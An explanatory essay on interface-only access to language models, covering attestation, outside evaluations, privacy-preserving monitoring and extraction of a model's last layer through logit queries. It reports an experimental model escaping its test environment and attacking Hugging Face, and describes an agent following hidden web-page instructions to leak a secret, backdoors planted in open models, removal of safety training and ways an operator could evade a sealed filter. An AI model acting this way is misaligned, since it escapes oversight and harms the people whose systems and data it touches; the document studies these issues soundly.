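# Interface-only access to language models and the verification of how they are deployed

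## What an inference interface hides, and from whom

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and code that uses them to continue a piece of text. Anyone who has both can run the model on their own hardware. Most people who use the strongest models have neither, and instead send text over a network to a company that runs the model and sends text back. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) defines this arrangement partly by the fact that customers lack information about the model's architecture and training and cannot inspect or change its internal states. Developers set these limits partly on purpose. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described the arrangement as separating the software as a tool from the software as information, so that people can use a model without learning enough to rebuild it.

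The service in the middle is an inference interface, which takes input, returns output and gives no other access. The model's internals are everything else it computes with or produces on the way to its final output. People disagree about how much of the internals outsiders should see. It is easier to establish who can see them today, by following a single request.

### One request, from the user's program to the GPU and back

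Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a broken build. The assistant, a program on the programmer's laptop, assembles a prompt from the instruction, some source files and descriptions of the tools the model may call, such as one that runs shell commands. It adds a key that identifies the paying account, encrypts everything with TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic, and sends it.

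TLS protects a message only between two endpoints. Many programs connect first to a router, a service that accepts requests under one account and forwards them to one of several model providers. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that a router has to end the user's TLS session and open a new one to the provider. It therefore holds the whole exchange in plain text, including the prompt, tool outputs, credentials and answer. Forwarding services of this kind work this way by design, so the exposure does not require a break-in.

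The request then reaches the host, which includes the machine that runs the model, its operating system, its administrators and its hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones). The serving software decrypts the message and usually adds the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, before it. The software then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them to a GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic.

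The inputs, weights and outputs have to be unencrypted while the model runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, explains that the computation consists of operations such as matrix multiplication, which need the actual values of the inputs and weights and produce the actual values of the outputs. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but in mid-2025 they were still too slow for models of this size.

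While the GPU works, it produces internals of several kinds. Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer of the network hands to the next. Some of them stay in memory as cached state, usually called the KV cache, which *SparSEEty* (2026) describes as the stored "key" and "value" vectors of every layer for every token so far; keeping them spares the GPU from recomputing the whole conversation for each new token. At the end of a pass come the logits, one raw score for every token the model could produce next. The software turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities by

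$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and draws the next token at random according to them. $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator or the user chooses. With three candidate tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the first a probability of about 0.67, and a temperature of 0.5 gives it about 0.87. The weights are the same in both cases.

A language model generates text one token at a time. In current models, many of the tokens never reach the user, because the model writes out a long stretch of reasoning before its answer. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns this raw reasoning. The user gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. Both come with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the user's program sends back on the next turn for the server to decrypt. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*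 describes a similar policy, except that OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens. In the sample response on that page, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so a customer would pay for all 1,186 and could read about a seventh of them.

The response returns by the same path as the request. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, written for companies that want to shield an inference service, lists the data that some component can handle in readable form while the service runs: weights, prompts, responses, KV cache, intermediate tensors (including activations) and request metadata.

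### Levels of access

Companies release these things in different combinations. The most restrictive releases only the output. For example, a developer who calls one of Anthropic's recent models with the default settings gets an answer and an empty reasoning field.

At the next level of access, the interface also returns token probabilities, usually as logarithms. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* describes an option that returns the log-probability of each chosen token and of up to 20 alternatives at every position. This level of access may be getting rarer. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no log-probabilities, although 2.5 Flash did. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support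 them. Both are customer reports, not statements of company policy.

With fine-tuning access, the user supplies training examples, the company adjusts a copy of the model on them, and the user can then query the result but never holds the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give the example of fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Researchers who have access to activations mostly have it for models whose weights are already public. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a shared cloud service that runs such models and lets people read their intermediate computations remotely, which helps those who cannot afford the hardware.

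The last level of access is the full weights, which also give whoever downloads them the activations, the logits and the raw reasoning text. OpenAI has released the weights of one model, gpt-oss. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, its guide for people who host the model themselves, covers the kind of reasoning text that OpenAI withholds from users of its hosted models.

Writers on AI auditing usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define these labels differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses black-box for queries and outputs, grey-box for limited access to the inner workings and white-box for full access, including fine-tuning. It adds a "de facto" white-box level, at which an auditor can run any process on the system but cannot copy its parameters. Charnock and colleagues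 keep the three names but move fine-tuning on custom data down to grey-box. They also count as black-box some things ordinary customers don't get, such as raw reasoning traces and versions of the model without safety training. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box for access to the logs, system prompts and tool records of a business that deploys another company's model, with no access to the model's internals. A reader who learns only that an auditor had grey-box access can't tell whether the auditor read activations or log files, so it is safer to name what the auditor was given.

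### Who can read what by default

The user usually sees less than the other parties involved in a hosted request. Cohere, which sells hosted models, names four others in a typical request in its *Security Model*: the infrastructure provider, the serving platform, the model provider and the service operator. It notes that each could access the customer's data in a conventional deployment. The number of separate companies varies, since a developer may run the service on its own machines or rented ones, or a cloud company may sell access to the model through its own interface. *OpenPcc* (2026) reports that a provider that controls its own servers can read all the inference data in plain text, and that when the provider rents a virtual machine, the cloud company can examine that machine's memory.

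Outside evaluators, whom developers or governments bring in to test a model for dangerous abilities, have no position in the path. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), their access is often limited to the black-box interface and depends on the developer's discretion, though the American and British government institutes have had deeper access in pre-release tests. The table below assumes a service with no special hardware protection.

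| Party | Prompts and answers | Hidden reasoning | Weights, activations, logits, cached state |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own | A summary or nothing | Nothing, or a few token probabilities |
| Router operator | Those of all its customers, with credentials | Whatever the provider sends the user | The same as the user |
| Host operator | All, through the machine's memory | All | All |
| Model developer | All if it runs the service, otherwise none | All if it runs the service | Weights always; the rest if it runs the service |
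| Outside evaluator | Those of its own tests | By agreement | Often nothing; more by agreement |

### Opacity and tampering

An inference service is opaque to a party who cannot read the model's internals or other people's traffic, so the same service can be opaque to its users and transparent to the staff who run its machines. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for private inference, has two conflicting goals: the user should not infer the weights, and the provider should not infer the prompt. Remote hosting alone achieves the first, if one sets aside attacks that reconstruct a model from its answers, as *SpliTEE* does. The second requires special hardware and a good deal of engineering. According to Cohere's page, even when the contents are safe, an observer may still learn the timing and size of messages and the name of the model called, among other details.

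Tampering is any change to the weights, code, settings or messages that the relying party has not accepted. The relying party is whoever depends on the service being what it is supposed to be, which here is usually the user. That party accepts, explicitly or not, a deployment configuration: the weights and their numerical precision, the code, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the filters, the logging, and who has network and administrator access. Every part of the configuration matters. Charnock and colleagues observe, for example, that the software scaffolding around a model can change its performance significantly while the model stays the same. Because tampering depends on what was accepted, a provider that switches to lower-precision weights to save money is tampering if the customer was promised full precision, but not if the customer agreed to the cheaper version.

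In practice, a router can violate one of the two properties without violating the other. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers, of which 9 inserted malicious tool calls into the answers passing through and 18 abused credentials they found in the traffic. The insertions are tampering. Abusing a credential requires reading a message but not changing it, so it is a failure of opacity against the router operator.

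Whether a deployment is opaque is a separate question from whether it runs the advertised model unmodified. An operator could quietly replace the advertised model with a smaller one in a service that no outsider can inspect, so that every answer comes from the wrong model. A university could run a public set of weights unmodified on its own machine, with every activation and log file open to its staff.

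### What a user can check alone

Unlike a customer of the closed service, the university's staff can check their deployment by comparing the weights file with the one the developer published, reading the code and rerunning a prompt. The customer has only text to go on, which is weak evidence because random sampling makes even an honest provider's service give different answers to the same prompt. La Malfa and colleagues count this randomness among the obstacles to reproducing results, along with the few settings that providers let customers control and the replacement of older models, possibly at short notice. Xie and colleagues observe that a program that reaches a model through a router cannot tell whether it received the provider's exact response or a substitute. The bill is also hard to check, since Anthropic charges for the full reasoning and its documentation warns that the billed count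 will not match the tokens the customer sees.

Each level of access that a developer withholds removes a way for users to notice that the service has changed. Statistical tests on the answers can still catch some substitutions, but users who want firmer evidence without seeing the internals need another source for it, and the main candidate is the hardware that runs the model.

That method uses a few ideas from cryptography and chip design. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the data changes the string, and finding two inputs with the same string is infeasible in practice. The university above would use a hash to compare its weights file with the published one. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a document, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this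 holder signed exactly this document.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from the host, so that even the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read or modify what runs inside. A TEE that protects a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine. Shielding the main processor is not enough for language models because prompts, weights and activations also pass through the GPU's memory, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Cohere therefore pairs a confidential virtual machine with a GPU that has its own protected mode.

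Shielding alone does not show a remote user what is running behind the shield, so the platform computes a measurement, a hash of the software and settings loaded at start-up. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of that measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The user's program checks the signature and compares the measurement with the reference value expected from an approved deployment. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, walks through a small working example. The user's program asks for the attestation before it sends any data, the server answers using keys burnt into its chips at manufacture, and the program compares the result with a measurement the group has published. The exchange of encrypted messages begins only after this check.

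If the check passes, the user has good evidence that nobody tampered with the server by loading unapproved software, but this alone doesn't show that their messages are hidden from the operator. Xie and colleagues write that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists an application that logs its users' messages among the things its protected design does not prevent. A server could pass attestation with software that copies every prompt to a file its operator can read. To rule that out, someone has to read the measured code.

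## Arguments for and against interface-only access

Users need hardware attestation only because somebody else runs the model. Developers have a commercial reason to keep the weights private, since they took a large investment to produce and anyone with a copy could use them. OpenAI gave a second reason when it released GPT-3 through an interface in 2020, which was that people could use a public copy to mass-produce disinformation. The safety reason is the contested one, because outsiders give up the means of checking a model in return for protection from what other people might do with it.

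### What a developer can do while it holds the weights

Shevlane, who called this arrangement structured access, began with the problem of publishing only part of dangerous software. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that its makers at Microsoft published without the final piece of code, which produces text, because they worried about offensive outputs. Some users were left with a chatbot that could not write, while others found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot, so no one got only the harmless uses.

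Hosting avoids the problem because customers can use the model without receiving the file. The developer can then set what Shevlane calls use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what. Some of these controls are built into the model, but many are ordinary procedures. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients can leave the medical text in the training data and turn away customers who plan to use it that way. With GPT-3, for example, OpenAI let customers extract keywords from text, banned spam, and decided case by case whether to allow social media posts. Because it could monitor traffic, it could also cut off customers who broke the rules.

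Controls on use do little if customers can retrain the model, so the developer also has to prevent modification and copying. It keeps the model file to itself, caps the number of queries to make it harder to train an imitation on the answers (distillation), and offers fine-tuning only on its own servers, where it can vet the changes. Hosting also lets the developer change its mind. Shevlane emphasizes this because it is hard to forecast what a technology will do, and nobody can recall a file that others have downloaded.

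In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) oppose publishing the weights of the most capable systems. They list what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit rates, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy. The developer can then influence the model's use only through the license terms and the behavior it trained into the model, and anyone who holds the weights can remove that behavior with further training. Toh and Jain cite Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

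That price is for an old model and may not apply to a recent one, but the weakness remains. In joint guidance on open-weight models published in October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance intact, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A safety test of the published model therefore reveals little about the versions other people make from it. Customers can sometimes remove safeguards from a closed model through a fine-tuning interface too, as Zhan and colleagues showed, but the provider can notice and withdraw the modified model.

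The effect of the controls also depends on which models people can download. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models and datasets, found that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff tried to analyze the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events with the strongest hosted models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

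A provider's refusal stops a user only if no downloadable model can do the same job, and by mid-2026 one could do demanding security work. This weakens Shevlane's case for interface-only access wherever open models already have the ability in question. The case still holds for abilities that only hosted models have, where the controls delay wider access until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion, advising defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own infrastructure and adding that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

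The same incident shows a different limit of interface-only access. Hugging Face did not know at first which model had driven the attack. *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, a later account by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, traces the attack to an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. An interface restrains customers, so it did not restrain a model running inside the company that held the weights.

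Shevlane considered the worry that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and he doubted that handing out copies spreads power. A person with a copy may use the technology as they like but gains no say over how others use it. Powerful institutions may also gain most from free availability, much as handcuffs on open sale mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. This is a fair answer to the claim that openness is automatically democratic, but it supports hosted models only where someone outside the company sets or checks the rules, and that person needs a way to see what the company is doing.

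### What users give up

La Malfa and colleagues observe that the most powerful and riskiest models are also the hardest to analyze. Their complaint and Shevlane's argument share a premise. The more dangerous a model might be, the more reason there is to withhold its weights and for outsiders to want to inspect it.

Interface-only access also hinders research. Once a provider withdraws a model, outside researchers can no longer repeat measurements on it or compare it with its successor. If they had kept a copy of the weights and code, they could rerun the experiment years later. Benchmarks also become less reliable, because commercial terms commonly let providers collect prompts and use them to improve their models. Test questions sent to a service may therefore end up in the next version's training data, which makes a good score less meaningful.

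Interface-only access also makes it harder to explain a model's answers. A user can ask a hosted model why it gave an answer, but the model generates that explanation in the same way as any other output. Techniques that trace an answer back through the model's activations require access to those activations, which the interface does not provide.

Holding a model's weights also protects against unannounced changes. A downloaded file stays the same until its holder alters it, and a holder who runs the model controls the rest of the deployment configuration. Hugging Face's experience shows that holding the weights also gives independence from a provider, which can refuse a lawful request when it is most needed. Hugging Face's staff noted that neither the attacker data nor the stolen credentials in the log had to leave their own environment.

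These advantages are expensive to obtain with the largest models. In 2024, La Malfa and colleagues cited seven-billion-parameter models that ran on one GPU with 28 gigabytes of memory. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model of 2026, has about 744 billion parameters, and the evaluation described below ran it on eight data-center GPUs. An organization that has to rent such a machine again depends on a host operator.

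### What moves to the deployer

Those who run the weights themselves also take on the provider's duties. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in the October guidance that hosted models frequently come with guardrails and security monitoring, while many open models come as files without these protections. They recommend that the organization running the model supply input filtering, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight, and that it be able to update these quickly. These measures are close to Shevlane's use controls, so when a company runs an open model for its own staff, most of the developer's powers pass to the company. They are lost only when the person holding the weights does not want them, which is the case that worried Shevlane.

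Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that both companies signed an industry letter supporting open weights in July, so their warnings carry some weight as concessions. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they sell mostly closed models, and Anthropic had not signed when the article appeared. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out another drawback, that self-hosted models may come without the indemnities many providers offer against claims over infringing or harmful output.

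The guidance also bears on inspection, the most cited benefit of openness. It recommends checking a file's cryptographic signature against the publisher's to establish where the file came from before testing how it behaves. Microsoft and NVIDIA explain, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated the problem by using a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the altered model met its trigger in a coding tool, it handed over the project's credentials. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

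A valid signature rules out such changes by third parties, but not a backdoor that the publisher trained into the model. Researchers at F5 Labs note that publishers of open-weight models mostly do not disclose their training data. The holder of the weights may inspect every number and still not know what to look for. Open weights keep a smaller advantage, since the holder can at least run any test that researchers later invent on the exact file in use.

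### Outside evaluators

The conflict over access to a model's internals is sharpest for evaluators who test whether the model is dangerous. They have the strongest case for access, but the developer has the most to lose if a leading model's weights leak through these evaluators.

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues described what testers miss when they can only send prompts and read answers. According to the public record at the time, voluntary outside audits of leading closed models worked this way. The paper's central argument is that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, cannot show that none does, because a model accepts far too many possible inputs to try them all. Testers therefore choose inputs that seem relevant to them and can easily miss backdoors and unusual triggers. They also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model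 or from the filters around it.

One of the paper's examples concerns sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor may fear that a model changes its answers once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With queries alone, the auditor can collect conversations in which this does not happen and hope that they are typical. With access to the model's internal activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do it, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This inference depends on the quality of the classifier, and Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect, but transcripts alone cannot provide this kind of evidence.

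Training a model to refuse may leave the underlying ability in place, and an auditor who can fine-tune the model can also check whether that ability comes back. Attack research also suggested that fuller access is useful. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by optimizing prompts on an open model, to which they had full access, and then trying them on the closed models.

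*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It argues that such access works for any type of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and produces results that reflect how the system behaves in practice. The last claim holds only if the auditor's queries reach the same deployment configuration that customers use. Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer who knows the test could adjust the model's answers to it. The two positions are partly compatible, since the paper treats black-box access as a minimum and asks where auditors need more.

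*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make such access possible. It also notes a gap between possible and existing infrastructure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues observe, does not specify what that means.

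Proposals for closing the gap differ mainly in where the evaluator works. Casper and colleagues described research interfaces that run an auditor's analysis remotely, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality duties modeled on financial auditing. They also mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites in person. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators must study a model's internals to uncover latent risks, and looked for secure ways to allow this. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, adds rules common in computer security, such as giving each evaluator the least access the task requires and ending it on a set date.

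Remote analysis could expose some of a model's weights even if the weights file stays on the server. Casper and colleagues note that a developer might safely share a small subset of the weights, but certain products of weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct parameters the developer never shared. Someone therefore has to decide which results may leave the server.

### Running the evaluator's tools next to the weights

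Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If they send the questions through the ordinary interface, the developer receives them in plain text and may train a later model on them, by accident or on purpose. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Contracts and promises not to log the questions reduce the risk, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to keep them.

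An attested environment is a compromise. After both sides check the attestation of a TEE, the developer uploads the weights and inference code, and the evaluator uploads the questions and analysis code. Nothing runs until both have approved the code, and only the agreed results come out. In PySyft, the system that Trask and colleagues used, the party that starts the environment has only one extra privilege, the ability to switch it off.

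The approval step is harder when the code is secret. A developer may not want an evaluator to read its inference code, but unread code could copy the evaluator's questions out of the environment. Trask and colleagues argue that any program can be broken down into elementary operations too simple to be secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The developer may therefore black out parts of its code if the environment can guarantee that those parts call only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network.

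Google DeepMind and its partners tried the scheme on a proprietary model in 2026 and announced the trial that August (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from a safety benchmark's reserve set, which no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a private set of its own. An earlier trial in 2024, between Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, used only public material, with the small model GPT-2 standing in for a secret one (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*).

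Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of its design. Gemini's code relied on proprietary operations that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or hold all of it to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system image to confirm its measurement, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation report. Google therefore owned the model, ran the machines and supplied part of the evidence meant to show that the questions were kept from Google. The pilot gives good protection against accidental leakage into training data, which was its main purpose, but it is much weaker evidence that an evaluator could rely on the method against a developer determined to cheat.

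The evaluators in that pilot still saw only outputs. A second line of work aims to give evaluators access to a model's internals. The fullest account of it is *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for Tinfoil, which sells the attested containers used in the work. Tinfoil's partner was Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, whose researchers ran GLM-5.1 inside a TEE with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out a model's activations.

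The tests mainly measured speed. A GPU normally records the sequence of operations for one token and replays it, so the main processor doesn't have to issue each instruction again. The tool has to switch this off because a replayed recording never runs the code that copies the activations. The main processor and the GPU then exchange many more messages, and in confidential mode the hardware encrypts every one. Confidential mode added about 33% to the running time for GLM-5.1 and 38% in another test, compared with 5 to 7% in ordinary use.

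In the accompanying timings, a run that took 0.445 seconds on the unmodified software took 1.567 seconds with the tool attached and 2.168 seconds with the tool in confidential mode. The tool alone, before any encryption, made the model about three and a half times slower. Neither slowdown looks prohibitive for an audit that lasts days and serves no customers.

This work shows that an interpretability tool can run inside a TEE on a very large model with tolerable overhead. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that Pour Demain also demonstrated its controls on who may access what. The rest is still a proposal, including the full set of methods in Pour Demain's design, which would let an auditor alter activations as well as read them. Most importantly, no developer brought secret weights in this work. GLM-5.1 is public, so a leak would have harmed nobody. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*,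 an abstract from the ICML machine-learning conference, similarly reports that the confidential hardware is ready for production but that the layer that would expose analytical signals to evaluators is a design that still needs to be built and tested.

One project protected secret weights and gave evaluators only answers, while the other gave evaluators activations from weights that were not secret. Giving evaluators activations from secret weights while keeping the weights protected would settle much of the argument over interface-only access. Trask and colleagues expect legal agreements and code review to be more difficult than the computing cost. Models that need many machines will also require protected links between them, which their single-GPU pilot did not test.

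### When a sealed service hides misuse

A trusted execution environment (TEE) that keeps the host operator from reading prompts also keeps it from seeing that a customer is planning an attack. This is a central problem for Shevlane's case for interface-only access, because a developer that cannot monitor its users loses one of the main powers it withheld the weights to keep. He mentioned briefly that monitoring can preserve privacy. Companies began to disagree seriously about how to do this once their models became good at hacking.

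Anthropic decided in 2026 to keep business customers' data for 30 days when they use its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that retention is essential to detect sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests, and that customers will probably dislike it. The first claim is hard to dispute, because questions that could each come from someone defending a system can together suggest an attack. An OpenAI manager gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

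OpenAI agrees that it needs context over time but holds that its staff don't need to read the messages. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI the category and severity of an alert. Customers can choose to share the messages if they want to appeal. Images flagged as possible child abuse material are an exception required by law.

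Customers have to trust that the preview's software behaves as described, and OpenAI promised a technical paper for September. Attestation could give them stronger evidence. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes putting the safety filters, access checks and audit logging inside the measured software. A user could then confirm that no person reads the prompts, and a regulator could confirm from the same attestation that every prompt goes through the filter. Flagged messages would go to another sealed system that makes the moderation decision.

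This works only for the deployment that produced the attestation. The operator could start a second virtual machine on the same hardware without any filter, and neither machine would detect the other. Gloria Z estimates that if an operator has 10,000 GPUs that each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, a hidden one percent of them could perform $10^{17}$ per second. After about 100 days they would reach $10^{24}$ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that the institute has proposed. This gap matters greatly to a regulator who distrusts the operator, but much less to a company that wants to catch abusive customers, because that company has no reason to evade its own filter.

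Even with a perfect filter inside a TEE, some information has to come out for anyone to act on it. Users may reasonably fear that a channel for safety alerts will also carry other data. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a rule called "confine or declare". Data derived from a user stays inside the TEE by default. Before any of it leaves, whether as a web search or as a report to the provider, the software must write the exact contents, the recipient and the reason into a log that the user can read.

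The CORDE system runs the log in a second TEE. The inference service sends its entry there and releases the data only after receiving confirmation that the entry is permanent. The user's program checks both services by attestation before it sends anything. It also checks that the inference service is bound to one particular log, identified by a cryptographic key, because a provider might otherwise record its disclosures in one log and show the user another. If someone has altered or deleted entries, the user gets an error when trying to read the log.

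In the paper's demonstration, an AI agent that holds a secret looks up a café's opening hours. The web page contains hidden instructions to send the secret to an outside address, and the agent obeys but mentions only the opening hours in its answer. CORDE does not prevent the leak, but the log shows the user exactly what the agent sent and to whom. On a benchmark of agent tasks, the declarations added 0.44% to the time taken, so speed is not an argument against them.

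The assumptions are more restrictive. Shiina and colleagues suppose that the provider avoids any misconduct that would leave a trace. A provider could, for instance, declare a message in a code that only it can read, and they rely on fear of later scrutiny to deter this, so somebody has to read the logs. Two other features limit how well the scheme addresses Anthropic's concern. It does not cover data combined from several users, although OpenAI names coordination across accounts as a pattern it needs to detect. It also lets the person under suspicion read the declaration, so an attacker would learn that the provider had received a report and what was in it. The log is meant to give honest customers this information. A provider tracking a hacking group would probably want to delay the notice, but any delay would again raise the question of what other data leaves without notice.

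In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges for these systems. Updates complicate attestation because misuse filters have to change as attackers change their methods, and each new filter inside the TEE produces a new measurement that doesn't match the old reference value. Users then need a trustworthy way to learn whether the provider improved the filter or added a way to read their messages.

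## What leaks through the interface itself

Shevlane's case for hosting rests on the assumption that customers can use a model without learning enough to rebuild it. This is only partly true, because a customer who sends enough ordinary requests can work out some facts about the weights and collect material for training an imitation. Anyone on the network path, even without an account, can also learn something from the size and timing of the encrypted messages.

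### Counting a model's dimensions

The last step inside a language model turns an activation vector $h$, with $d$ entries, into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. It is a single matrix multiplication:

$$z = Wh$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per vocabulary item and $d$ columns, and the vocabulary is usually much larger than $d$. The first LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and a $d$ between 4,096 and 8,192. Each list of 32,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns, so all the lists someone collects span at most $d$ dimensions.

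Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and $d = 2$, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three prompts produce the activation vectors $(2,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(3,-1)$. Multiplying each by $W$ gives the logit lists

$$z^{(1)} = (2,1,3,1), \quad z^{(2)} = (1,3,4,-2), \quad z^{(3)} = (3,-1,2,4)$$

An outsider can see from these lists alone that $z^{(3)} = 2z^{(1)} - z^{(2)}$. Any further prompt gives another combination of $z^{(1)}$ and $z^{(2)}$, so the rank, which is the number of linearly independent lists, stays at 2, and the outsider can infer that $d = 2$. The first two lists, written side by side as columns, equal $W$ multiplied by the 2-by-2 matrix of activation vectors, so the outsider also learns $W$ up to that unknown matrix.

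Rounding errors in real models make every new list look slightly independent of the others. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, therefore computed singular values, which measure how much each extra dimension contributes, and looked for the point where they drop sharply. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with $d = 2{,}048$, the number of sizable singular values grew with each query until it levelled off at about 2,048. The method came within one dimension of the true size for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 rather than the published 768, and the researchers found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

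### The 2024 extraction and what followed

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned complete lists of logits. Google's and OpenAI's interfaces returned log-probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, a feature meant for steering the model's wording. The researchers used the bias to bring other tokens into the returned group a few at a time, then corrected for it. They repeated this across the vocabulary and over many prompts to get the full lists. OpenAI permitted the test on five of its models and confirmed the sizes the researchers found.

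| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension $d$ | Cost of finding $d$ | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers did not extract the last layer of the models for which they estimated extraction costs, because they wanted to keep those weights secure. For ada and babbage, the recovered layer was nearly identical to the real one, apart from an unknown $d$-by-$d$ matrix like the small one in the toy example.

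This is one layer of many. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the next layer, since the steps below this one are not linear, and they expected no immediate practical harm. A model's width does hint at its total size, which developers such as OpenAI had declined to publish. Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness at about the same time, so an attacker could probably have found it too.

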